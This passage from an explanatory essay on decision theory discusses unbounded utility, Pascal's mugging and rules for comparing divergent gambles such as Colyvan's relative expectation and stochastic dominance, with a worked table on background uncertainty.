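*Utility need not be bounded* takes this approach, starting with acts that have finitely many outcomes and adding infinite gambles only as limits of these. This allows the St. Petersburg game, which has infinite utility, but excludes a version in which every second prize becomes a loss, much as some functions have no integral. The paper argues that Savage's axioms rule out too much, because they also forbid a game whose prizes grow by a fixed amount each time, even though its expected value is finite. Wakker (1993), in *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models*, had already extended Savage's theorem to unbounded utility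 using a condition on gambles whose extreme outcomes are cut off. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem, the other classic foundation for expected utility, covers only gambles with finitely many outcomes. As *VNM agents and lotteries involving an infinite number of possible outcomes* explains, it doesn't prove that a rational agent must maximise expected utility over infinite ones.

None of these changes protects Pascal from the mugger. He is comparing his wallet with a gamble that has two outcomes, and an agent that values each day equally should still pay. The devil's tickets also have two outcomes. A theory can therefore exclude every gamble with infinitely many outcomes, and with them every divergent sum, and still be fanatical. This is strong evidence that the mugging, unlike divergence, doesn't require infinitely many outcomes.

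Leaving infinite gambles out of the theory may not be enough to exclude them. One reader of *Utility need not be bounded* imagined a stranger who claims to be God and offers a pathological version of the St. Petersburg game for $1,000, and asked whether the author gave this a probability of zero. The author replied that such games are outside the scope of utility theory. The reader objected that some people think the offer is possible and have preferences about it, so a theory that excludes such games leaves out some of their preferences.

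Christiano raises a similar difficulty for the view that each decision has only finitely many possible outcomes. There are infinitely many decisions a person might face, and the person's parents affect all of them in deciding how to raise the child, so the parents' decision seems to have infinitely many possible outcomes. Russell and Isaacs add that there is no finite list of everything you might see when you look out of the window. They also argue that the usual reasons for accepting the axioms in finite cases, such as avoiding plans that are sure to be worse, apply equally to infinite ones.

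A commenter on Christiano's post prefers to allow infinite gambles as long as very good and very bad outcomes are unlikely enough for expected utility to converge. However, under a universal prior, expected utility doesn't converge for any unbounded computable utility function, so an agent with that prior would have to change its beliefs as well as its axioms. Bostrom's Pascal can therefore use this approach to separate the two problems, but the agent in de Blanc's theorem can't.

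### Rules for comparing divergent gambles

One can look for a better way to compare divergent gambles instead of excluding them. Mark Colyvan's relative expectation takes the difference in value between two acts in each possible state, multiplies it by the probability of that state, and adds up the results. This correctly puts the Petrograd game $1 ahead of the St. Petersburg game.

Suppose that Bostrom's Pascal will also play a St. Petersburg game for happy days tomorrow, whatever he does tonight. Paying the mugger and refusing then both have infinite expected value, so expected value no longer favors paying. Under Colyvan's rule, tomorrow's game makes no difference, because it adds the same prize to both acts in each state. The rule therefore removes the divergence, but it also favors paying the mugger again, by 99 days.

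Ord's hyperreal totals lead to the same conclusion. But Russell and Isaacs's argument makes it hard to treat such totals as ordinary utilities. The St. Petersburg game has an infinite total, ω. Anything certain to be worth ω would be better than every prize in the game, and so better than the game itself, even though their totals are equal. Ord could deny that any single outcome is worth ω, but then the game would have a value that no outcome could have.

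Colyvan's rule doesn't always produce an answer. It can't compare Russell's gambles W and X, although W is clearly better. W is ahead when the bonus coin lands heads and X is ahead when it lands tails, and the weighted sum of the leads is infinite in both cases. The rule also fails when an agent with a universal prior and an unbounded computable utility function compares paying with refusing, because the weighted sum of the differences between the acts diverges. It therefore can't rank the two acts or recover the verdict that the agent should pay.

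Stochastic dominance does rank W above X, because the ranking depends only on the chance of reaching each level of value, not on which states the outcomes occur in. But it doesn't by itself determine whether Pascal should pay the mugger. Refusing is more likely to give him at least one day, and paying is more likely to give him a quadrillion, so neither act dominates. As Russell explains, Christian Tarsney (2020) defends a theory in which stochastic dominance is the only requirement. On this theory, a fanatical gamble is neither better nor worse than the safe option, so Pascal may pay or refuse. Russell calls this a half-hearted rejection of fanaticism.

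The verdict can change when Pascal is also uncertain about things he can't affect. One of Russell's proofs shows how. To illustrate with small numbers, suppose you can save one life for certain or take a 10% chance of saving 11, and the number of lives in a distant galaxy depends on the same random draw as the gamble.

| Event | Chance | Distant lives | Total if you save one for certain | Total if you gamble |
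|---|---|---|---|---|
| The gamble would win | 10% | 0 | 1 | 11 |
| Losing event 1 | 9% | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Losing event 2 | 9% | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| … | … | … | … | … |
| Losing event 10 | 9% | 10 | 11 | 10 |

Both choices give totals from 1 to 11. The safe choice has a 10% chance of 1 and the gamble has a 10% chance of 11, with a 9% chance of each remaining total in both cases. The gamble therefore stochastically dominates the safe choice. The same construction works for a 1 in 10^16 chance of saving 10^16 + 1 lives, with 10^16 losing events in place of ten. Anyone who also thinks the distant lives shouldn't affect the choice must prefer the long shot even when there are no distant lives. This preference is again fanatical, although every gamble involved has finitely many outcomes.

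The table links the distant lives to the draw, although real background uncertainty would hardly depend on it. But Russell reports Tarsney's result that independent uncertainty can have the same effect if very good and very bad outcomes are likely enough. So under Tarsney's theory, whether Pascal must pay may depend on how uncertain he is about the rest of the universe.

For an agent with a universal prior, paying stochastically dominates refusing only if paying is at least as likely to reach every level of utility as refusing is. If some hypothesis about a reward for refusing makes refusing even slightly more likely to reach one of those levels, stochastic dominance doesn't require the agent to pay.
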